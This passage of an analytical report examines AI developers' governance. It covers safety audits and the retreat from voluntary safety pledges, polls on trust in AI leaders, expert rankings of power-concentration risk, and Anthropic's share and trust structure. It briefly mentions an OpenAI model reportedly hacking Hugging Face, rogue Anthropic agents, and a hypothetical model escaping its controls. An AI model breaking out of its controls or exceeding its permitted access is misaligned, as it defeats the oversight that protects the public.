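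No company scored above a C+. The reviewers gave their worst marks for existential safety, and one judged Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its internal safety advisers, and couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' approval. These last two criticisms help in judging a company's claim to be a steward because they concern who can overrule its leaders.

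The index reflects the institute's own view of what a responsible company would do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of the ten indicators in one area of the index, so they probably had a limited effect on the overall grades.

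A narrower audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies only on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of a model's training data to how people use the finished model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, but some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. Klyman also worked on the White House audit, and took a job at Google after the team had finalised the transparency scores.

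| Company | White House indicators met, to end of 2024 | Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | Safety Index, existential safety | Transparency index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ | Fell 5 points |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ | Fell 14 points |
| Google, including DeepMind | 77% | C | D | Fell 6 points |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F | Fell 29 points, to 31 |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F | New in 2025, with 14 |

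All three audits depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that runs mediocre safety tests and publishes 200 pages about them would probably score higher than one that runs excellent tests and publishes a paragraph. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

Companies' cooperation with the auditors also affects their scores, and it has declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic did not prepare a report, so the researchers compiled one for it. xAI answered the Safety Index survey for earlier editions but not in 2026.

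The Safety Index comes closest to grading conduct in its section on current harms, which includes benchmark results and news of serious incidents. xAI failed this section. The reviewers cited reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. They also considered lawsuits filed against OpenAI and Google over suicides, though a lawsuit is an allegation until a court decides it. In most other sections, reviewers can hardly distinguish a company that neglects safety work from one that doesn't disclose it.

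### OpenAI's computing power for superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve "superalignment", the problem of getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

This would have been a strong signal of commitment, because computing power was scarce and every chip the team used was one that OpenAI couldn't use to train or run a product. But the promise was smaller than it sounded. It covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so if the company's computing power later grew fivefold, the team's share would be only 4% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how much the team would get each year, so it could have provided almost nothing for three years and still said that the rest was coming.

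OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune then reported, citing several unnamed people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20% it had promised.

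OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. Neither answer explained what had happened to the 20%. OpenAI might have kept to the spirit of the promise if other groups used a lot of computing power for safety research, and it could have supported that claim by publishing the amount they used.

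The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not deliver what most people would have understood it to be promising, although Leike had obvious reasons to be frustrated and most of Fortune's sources were anonymous. The public learned about the shortfall only because people left and talked. OpenAI benefited from the announcement as soon as it was made, when researchers choosing an employer could not check how many chips the team would get.

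### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic as the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to do more to block such requests and to stop anyone from stealing the model. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements for its models. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

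According to Anthropic (2026), the policy pushed it to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards. It also says it has taken precautions when it couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. If this account is accurate, Anthropic kept an inconvenient promise even when uncertainty gave it an excuse not to.

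The policy's history includes some smaller lapses and changes. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). It then doubled the interval between tests to six months, which it said would prevent rushed work. In the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it changed the security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but an employee who knows the systems well is an obvious theft risk.

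On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says these goals are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A later revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that may elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, a say in choosing the reviewers.

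Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Little government action.** It had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
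- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security for model weights, and that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more emphasis on competition, telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

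The third reason is the most convincing. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead. The unclear thresholds are a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because a company can promise to treat doubtful cases as dangerous, as Anthropic had already done with its third level of safeguards.

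People also disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to pause development even if its competitors didn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by a writer who had promoted such policies from the beginning, says that a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. A commenter replied by citing an earlier description of these policies, in which developers would delay their work "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter admitted that this didn't explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange if it applied only when everyone else delayed too. That seems right, and Anthropic's first policy was worded more strongly. Even if Anthropic hoped it would never have to pause, it could still have promised to do so.

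Some critics preferred the open change to a quiet one. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but thinks that officially withdrawing one shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. GovAI also prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but since any company can do that, the clarification isn't much of a substitute for a promise.

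### Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5

Google made a less demanding promise. Under the White House commitments, it agreed to publish reports on its models, including the results of safety evaluations. It also committed to transparency at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the audit of the White House commitments, Google met six of the seven indicators for public reporting, but that score is based on evidence only up to December 2024.

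Three months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published the card about three weeks later. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls the delay significant and notes that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments.

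Google said that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It later said that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Those tests may well have been good, but the public was already using the model, and calling it experimental made it no safer. If that label justified the delay, a company could postpone any safety report indefinitely.

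Google's lapse was a much smaller failure than OpenAI's, because Google eventually published the information and the delay probably harmed nobody. Meta did worse on the same kind of disclosure. According to Stanford HAI, it released no technical report for Llama 4, its main model at the time. Google's lapse is still informative because the promise was so easy to keep. Google presumably had the test results already, and needed only to write them up or wait a few weeks.

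### Can a promise bind one company alone?

Anthropic has retreated from its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped theirs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that voluntary safeguards are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

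In its new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

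This argument works better for some dangers than for others. If the danger is that someone will build an uncontrollable AI, a pause by one company helps only if it slows the others or gives people time to prepare. Formal models of racing can help answer whether it would. But some dangers come from a particular model. Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, and hackers could easily steal it. Locking it away would remove that danger even if OpenAI kept developing its own models, unless a competitor's model was just as capable and just as easy to steal or misuse.

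A company that paused alone might also persuade people. Anthropic says ambiguous test results gave it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. A company that gave up billions of dollars in sales because it was afraid of its own model would have a much stronger case, and its warning would be hard to dismiss as marketing. But it could probably do this only once or twice before its customers and researchers left for a competitor.

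Critics can reply that Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals. If a company can drop a safety promise as soon as competition makes it hard to keep, the promise protects the public only when protection is least needed. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The numerical example supports part of this criticism. In a fierce race, the three-month wait costs even the careful developer $120 million, more than its reputation is worth, so it would drop the pledge too. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence that it is careless, but good evidence that its care can't be relied on to withstand competition. Still, it goes too far to say that the promise was never a safeguard, because it led to better filters against weapons questions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks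 within months.

Those frameworks are some of the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", but the companies' influence on each other can also lower standards. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It may have decided this independently, but if the most careful company adjusts to its competitors, they influence it at least as much as it influences them.

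By the middle of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all said they would support slowing or pausing under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute objects that none of them had committed to go first or defined what would trigger a pause and who would judge whether it could end. A conditional promise can still be useful. If three companies each agree to stop when the other two do, and an inspector can confirm that they have stopped, none of them has to fall behind. Without inspection, each company could wait indefinitely for the others to stop. OpenAI's pause that September is better evidence of restraint than its statement of support, because the pause delayed the company's work.

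Outside penalties could make promises harder to abandon. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what a company has to do, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require evidence that the public can check. Some governments have gone further and made safety frameworks compulsory. But under California's SB 53, developers still write their own frameworks and can revise them. The law was in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

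## Whom the public trusts, and how experts rank the risk of concentrated power

Altman has asked the world to trust OpenAI, and Anthropic made trust the subject of a Super Bowl campaign, so both companies evidently want the public's trust. American polls from 2026 suggest that neither has won it. But the polls are a poor guide to which leader deserves trust, partly because many people have never heard of some of the leaders.

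### Nine leaders and a yes-or-no question

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Lahiri (2026) reports in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* that a majority distrusted every one of the nine leaders listed.

| Leader | Company | Trust | Don't trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | 65% |
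| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 69% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, including xAI | 30% | 70% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 71% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Between 26% and 29% | Just over 70% |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet, Google's parent | 26% | 74% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 76% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21% | 79% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir (chief executive) | 19% | 81% |

Huang's range comes from TechSpot, which ranks him between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* puts distrust of him at around 70%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are effectively tied. The seven-point gap between Altman and Amodei is probably not due to chance alone.

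*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the poll's answers as "trust" and "don't trust". The two shares add up to 100% for every leader with exact figures, so either the poll had no "don't know" option or CNBC left those answers out of its results. If people had to choose, someone who had never heard of Amodei may well have said "don't trust" because they had no reason to trust a stranger.

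### How fame affects the ranking

Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports on an April survey that asked 2,000 US adults for their opinions of technology executives and let them say if they weren't familiar with them. Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) puts the share who didn't know Musk at only 2%. Verasight also asked about Altman and Huang, and Huang's results were the most favourable of the four.

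| Leader | Not familiar | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among those with an opinion either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 45% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% | 48% |
| Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% | 42% |
| Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% | 39% |

Among people who had an opinion, Amodei did better than both Altman and Musk. In the August poll he did worse than both.

Altman's greater fame could account for all of his lead over Amodei or none of it, depending on how people answered about names they didn't recognise. We can estimate this roughly by assuming that the young people in CNBC's poll were as unfamiliar with each leader as adults in general. If everyone who didn't know a leader answered "don't trust", Amodei's 24% came entirely from the half who knew him, so 48% of that half trusted him. The equivalent figures for Altman and Musk would be 45% and 31%. But some people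 probably trust someone they don't know who has an important job. If one in ten did, the figures would be 38% for Amodei and 40% for Altman. If one in five did, Altman's lead would be as wide as it was in the poll.

The two surveys also differ in other ways. Verasight asked all adults whether they had a favourable opinion, which isn't the same as trusting someone with AI. Opinions may also have changed between April and August, when TechSpot noted that an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face and that Anthropic had had its own incidents with rogue AI agents.

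Young people probably know the AI companies better than their elders. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March for *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* Those aged 18 to 30 were 13 points more likely than those over 65 to have heard of OpenAI. Overall, 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. To check for careless answers, the researchers included an invented company in the list, and only 1.8% claimed to know it.

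Almost everyone knows Musk, but few people know his AI company, so many of those who rated him on AI were presumably thinking of Tesla, X or his politics. Publicity also seems to have had a limited effect on how many people know Anthropic. More than half of voters didn't recognise its name, even though its dispute with the Pentagon had made big headlines in early 2026. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company, though recognising its name doesn't mean approving of what it did. The dispute may have contributed to the gap between the parties, but so may education, since people with postgraduate degrees knew Anthropic much better than people who had stopped at high school.

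### What people may mean by "responsibly"

Respondents' ranking of the AI leaders did not resemble the Future of Life Institute's safety grades for their companies. Anthropic had the best grade, a C+, and xAI had an F, but Musk scored six points higher than Amodei. If respondents had been judging how carefully each company handles dangerous models, their ranking should have looked at least a little like the grades. Both the grades and the poll have flaws, and few of the people polled are likely to have read a safety report.

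Respondents may have been thinking of jobs instead. In the same poll, 45% expected AI to hurt their careers and only 10% expected it to help. Nearly 80% took a negative view of the US economy, and 45% named housing as a source of financial pressure. A 25-year-old who can't find a decent job has an obvious reason to distrust billionaires who say they are automating work, regardless of what those billionaires do about biological weapons. Karp and Thiel may have come last because of Palantir's government work. TechSpot points out that the company has helped the US government find people to deport and has supplied the Pentagon with targeting systems.

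Amodei has faced the charge that his warnings put people off AI. In a long post on X in August, he denied that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom but accepted that there were trust issues, according to Fortune (2026). The poll partly supports him, because young people distrusted Zuckerberg and Huang, who have mostly played down the danger, nearly as much as they distrusted him. If warnings were the main cause of distrust, Zuckerberg and Huang should have done much better.

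Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* makes a similar point about jobs. After earlier predictions of mass layoffs, technology leaders have begun to say that AI will help workers rather than replace them. Brookings thinks this misdiagnoses the problem, because much of the younger generation believes it is on the losing side, and only policy can change who loses. That seems right about jobs, since a softer message doesn't give anyone a job and may make people who remember the earlier one more suspicious.

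This weakens one of the ways reputation is supposed to keep companies careful. If the public can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it won't reward the careful one. The reward has to come from people who look more closely, such as researchers choosing an employer or a bank deciding which model to give its customer data to. Amodei's own examples of the "race to the top" were mostly about recruits and customers, so his argument can hold even if the public can't tell developers apart. But it then relies on a fairly small group of people, whose priorities may differ from everyone else's.

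### Trust in businesses, AI companies and government

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on the annual Bentley University and Gallup survey, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That is down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell much more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The survey question covers businesses in general, including supermarkets and insurers as well as frontier developers, so the results reveal little about trust in the companies that build the models.

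Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* compares AI companies with other groups by net trust, the share of people who trust a group to use AI responsibly minus the share who don't.

| Who uses the AI | Net trust |
|---|---|
| The respondents themselves | +16 |
| Family members | +7 |
| Friends | +5 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large technology companies | −18 |
| News organisations | −22 |
| Social media | −23 |
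| Hollywood | −27 |

The federal government also scored below AI companies on this measure of public trust. That weakens the argument that the state should take over from the companies because the public doesn't trust them.

But people may distrust the government's own use of AI and still want it to regulate the industry. In CNBC's poll, 40% of young adults said the federal government should set the rules for AI, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and only 8% said there should be no regulation.

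A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 came closer to the idea of stewardship by asking whether the organisations leading AI development represent people's interests. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 5% of the 1,397 adults said these organisations do and 47% said they don't. Nearly half took neither position, so the poll doesn't show that 95% feel unrepresented. Still, 5% is very little support for leaders who say they are building AGI on everyone's behalf.

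The leaders usually say that they act for humanity, but all of these polls asked only Americans, and opinion elsewhere may differ. Lahiri cites a survey by Verian for the European Commission in which 55% of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited. The questions are too different for a direct comparison. Europeans were also cautious, and 84% said that AI and robots need careful management.

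### People use AI that they don't trust

The same Quinnipiac poll suggests that use is a bad measure of trust, though a company might argue that the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use its products are better evidence than what people tell pollsters. The share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% a year later, but the share who trusted what AI told them most or almost all of the time hardly changed, at only 21%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in its headline that Americans' use of AI is increasing "while views on it sour".

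A student may reasonably use a chatbot because her classmates do and she doesn't want to fall behind, while also thinking the company behind it is reckless. Her reasoning resembles that of developers who say they have to keep building because their rivals will. Since using a product doesn't necessarily show trust in the company, a jump in downloads after a company takes a public stand would be hard to interpret. Some new users would approve of the stand, but others would only have heard of the product for the first time. The number who stayed and paid for several months would be more informative than the number who came in the first week.

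### Who should oversee AI, and whether a pause would help

Just Capital, an organisation that rates large companies on how well they meet the public's expectations, surveyed 1,000 US adults online on 18 August 2026. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked who should monitor AI development and safety, and found no consensus:

- 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.
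- 18% chose a coalition of AI technology leaders.
- 13% chose an international board of industry experts.
- 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress.
- 20% weren't sure.

The remaining 15% or so chose a bipartisan committee of Congress. About 38% chose either the committee or the federal agency, close to the 40% of young adults who told CNBC that the federal government should set the rules. An agency that can block a product resembles what Amodei proposed in the summer. But 29% chose either the industry coalition or the supervised association, which would let the industry do much of the monitoring. Among people who used AI every day, 29% chose the coalition alone.

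The survey also found that 72% of adults favoured a pause or slowdown to allow closer checks on each new model, as did 78% of people who used AI every day. Of all adults, 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, and 51% said it would increase their trust in AI companies. Most of them expected a small increase, with only 18% saying they would trust the companies a lot more.

These answers probably exaggerate how much a real pause would do. The question gave a good reason for the pause, and most people like the idea of careful evaluation. It also asked respondents to predict their own feelings, which people do badly. Real pauses tend to follow bad news. Someone who reads that a developer has stopped training because a model escaped its controls may be glad it stopped but more worried about the company.

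Just Capital has a commercial interest in the survey it sponsored. It sells companies a product that compares them with the public's expectations, and in its report it recommends that product to readers who want to build trust. The figures may still be right, but the survey didn't use a random sample, so its margin of error can't be calculated.

The public also saw drawbacks to a pause. About 40% of adults said it would be a major problem if a pause caused the US to lose its technological or military dominance, and 33% said the same about more competition from Chinese models. Daily users worried more than average about every drawback the survey listed, yet they were the strongest supporters of a pause. They apparently thought a pause was worth the drawbacks, though nobody asked them how long a pause they would accept or what they would give up for it.

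The survey doesn't separate one company pausing alone from the whole industry pausing together, the distinction that matters most for Anthropic's old promise. An experiment could do this better than a poll. Researchers could tell one group of people that a named company had decided to hold back its next model for three months, and tell another that an outside inspector had ordered the same company to do so. A third group would read only a neutral description of the model. If trust rose only in the group that read about the inspector, the company's own claims would be doing very little to increase trust in it. Repeating the experiment with Altman's name and then with Amodei's would also show how much of any effect depended on the person, without differences in fame distorting the result.

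### What 272 experts said about concentrated power

Experts are less likely than the public to confuse a company's fame with its conduct, though they have biases of their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the next five years. The researchers used the Delphi method, with three rounds of anonymous answers. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that are only about definitions.

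The experts rated risks in the areas they knew. For each risk, they estimated how likely the harm was to reach each of five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. They made these estimates for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical and cost-effective measures against the risks.

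| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Power centralization came fourth out of 24 risks for severity, but the top five are so close that their order means very little. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was the third highest of these five, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%, so it could belong above weapons or below racing. All the experts also picked the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own field. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Random picks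 would have given each risk 12.5%.

The study's broad definitions help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe is as high as 18%. "Power centralization" covers both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. One expert may have imagined a government that nobody can remove, and another a few companies that get very rich while wages fall. The threshold for catastrophe is also uneven, since the end of democracy would qualify, and so might a monopoly that cost its customers $100 billion over five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level might not be equivalent, and that their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated forecasts. The result is therefore good evidence that experts put concentrated power among the most serious risks from AI, but weak evidence of how likely any particular outcome is, such as a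 single company taking control.

In the second scenario, practical measures cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, but from power centralization by only about two-fifths. Power centralization was one of five risks that stayed above 10%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. Some measures against racing might also make concentration worse. For example, if a government reduced racing by licensing only two companies to train frontier models, those two would become more powerful. The study can't confirm this explanation because it described the measures in a single sentence, so each expert may have pictured a different set.

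Saeri and colleagues also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for managing it. The experts agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization. Across nearly all the risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, and rated governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high. They assigned comparatively little to the companies that supply chips, data centres and data, even though AI developers need them.

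The responsibility rating for developers does not support the stewardship argument, because the study defines responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence. An oil company would score highly for oil spills on the same definition. The experts were saying that developers ought to reduce the risks they create. Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers under competitive pressure will do enough voluntarily. The experts also did not want developers to reduce the risks alone. One wrote that governments have "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies".

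## Who can outvote whom: charters, trusts and founder shares

Some developers answer doubts about voluntary restraint by pointing to legal limits on what they can do, such as charters, trusts and special shares. How well these limits work depends on who can remove them. A company's mission doesn't really bind a chief executive who can rewrite it or replace the directors who are supposed to enforce it.

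### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. Buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in how it is run.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a fairly weak constraint, because Delaware law gives directors a lot of freedom in how they balance the two. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance them, which excludes anyone else affected by Anthropic's decisions. At a listed company,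 the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, that was about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

The prospectus divides votes and profits among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
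| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with a single share | No |

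The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their investment would. Before the listing, Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders together own roughly an eighth. In the legal filing that gives the founders control, Anthropic justifies their extra votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted by KSL.

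### A vote on a shareholder proposal

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its full safety tests two months before releasing any frontier model, and every Class A shareholder outside the founding group supports the proposal.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders has 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares, or 11.2% together. The other Class A shareholders have 38.7%, and the Class F share has the remaining 50.1%. Financial Express explains that the continuing founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share, with one vote each. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it.

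| How the founders vote | For the proposal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven against | 38.7% | 61.3% | Fails |
| Four against, three for | 43.5% | 56.5% | Fails |
| Four for, three against | 95.2% | 4.8% | Passes |
| Three for, three against, one abstains | About 89% | About 10% | Passes |

In the second case, four people who own less than a tenth of the company defeat everyone else, including three of their co-founders. In the fourth case, most of the founders can't agree, so under a deadlock rule the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Public shareholders can therefore win without the founders' support only when the founders are divided. Even then, the board may be able to ignore the result, because most shareholder proposals in the United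 States are advisory.

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If all of them did so, and the new owners voted independently, the founders would make less money from a reckless decision but would still have the power to make one, with about 52% of the general vote.

### Electing the board and dismissing the chief executive

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust's Class T share elects four directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the general vote decides the other three. If public investors nominated three candidates and the founders opposed them, the candidates would lose by 61.3% to 38.7%. The founders could not use the same votes to remove one of the trust's directors, because the Class F share doesn't count in those elections. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who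 will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together as if they were shares of one vote.

NDTV Profit notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade the directors it elects, or replace them with people who agreed, and those directors could then outvote the other three.

That majority is narrow. In October 2026, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three trust directors and three shareholder directors (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor) on the board, and the company's charter let the chief executive break ties. A court seems very unlikely to let a chief executive cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, but he could presumably have broken ties on most other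 questions. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes one of the trust's seats under the new structure as "trickier" than the others. If the trust can't freely fill all four seats, it doesn't have a dependable majority.

The trust has even less control over individual models. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly excludes daily management and strategy from the trust's authority. If testers found that a new model could help someone make a nerve agent, and executives still planned to release it three days later, the trustees could object and start replacing directors, but they could not order the company to wait.

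### Who appoints the trustees

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the original five in 2023, and one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, now chairs the trust. In October 2026, one of the five seats was empty, and the other members were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

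In the prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants trustees to have. None of these four trustees made a career in it. The original group included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, but he left in 2024. Zvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. This may not matter if the trustees get good advice. Someone who ran a central bank during a financial crisis has also at least made high-stakes decisions with poor information. But a dispute over whether to release a model might depend on technical evidence that the company's own researchers produced and understand much better than the trustees do.

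The trust also took nearly three years to get its majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the original plan, under which it would appoint one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. The trust would also receive advance notice of certain important board decisions. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. The company had dropped its promise to pause seven weeks earlier, so that decision shows little about what the trust would do with a majority.

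### Who can change the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe, since the structure was an experiment and the trustees might be incompetent.

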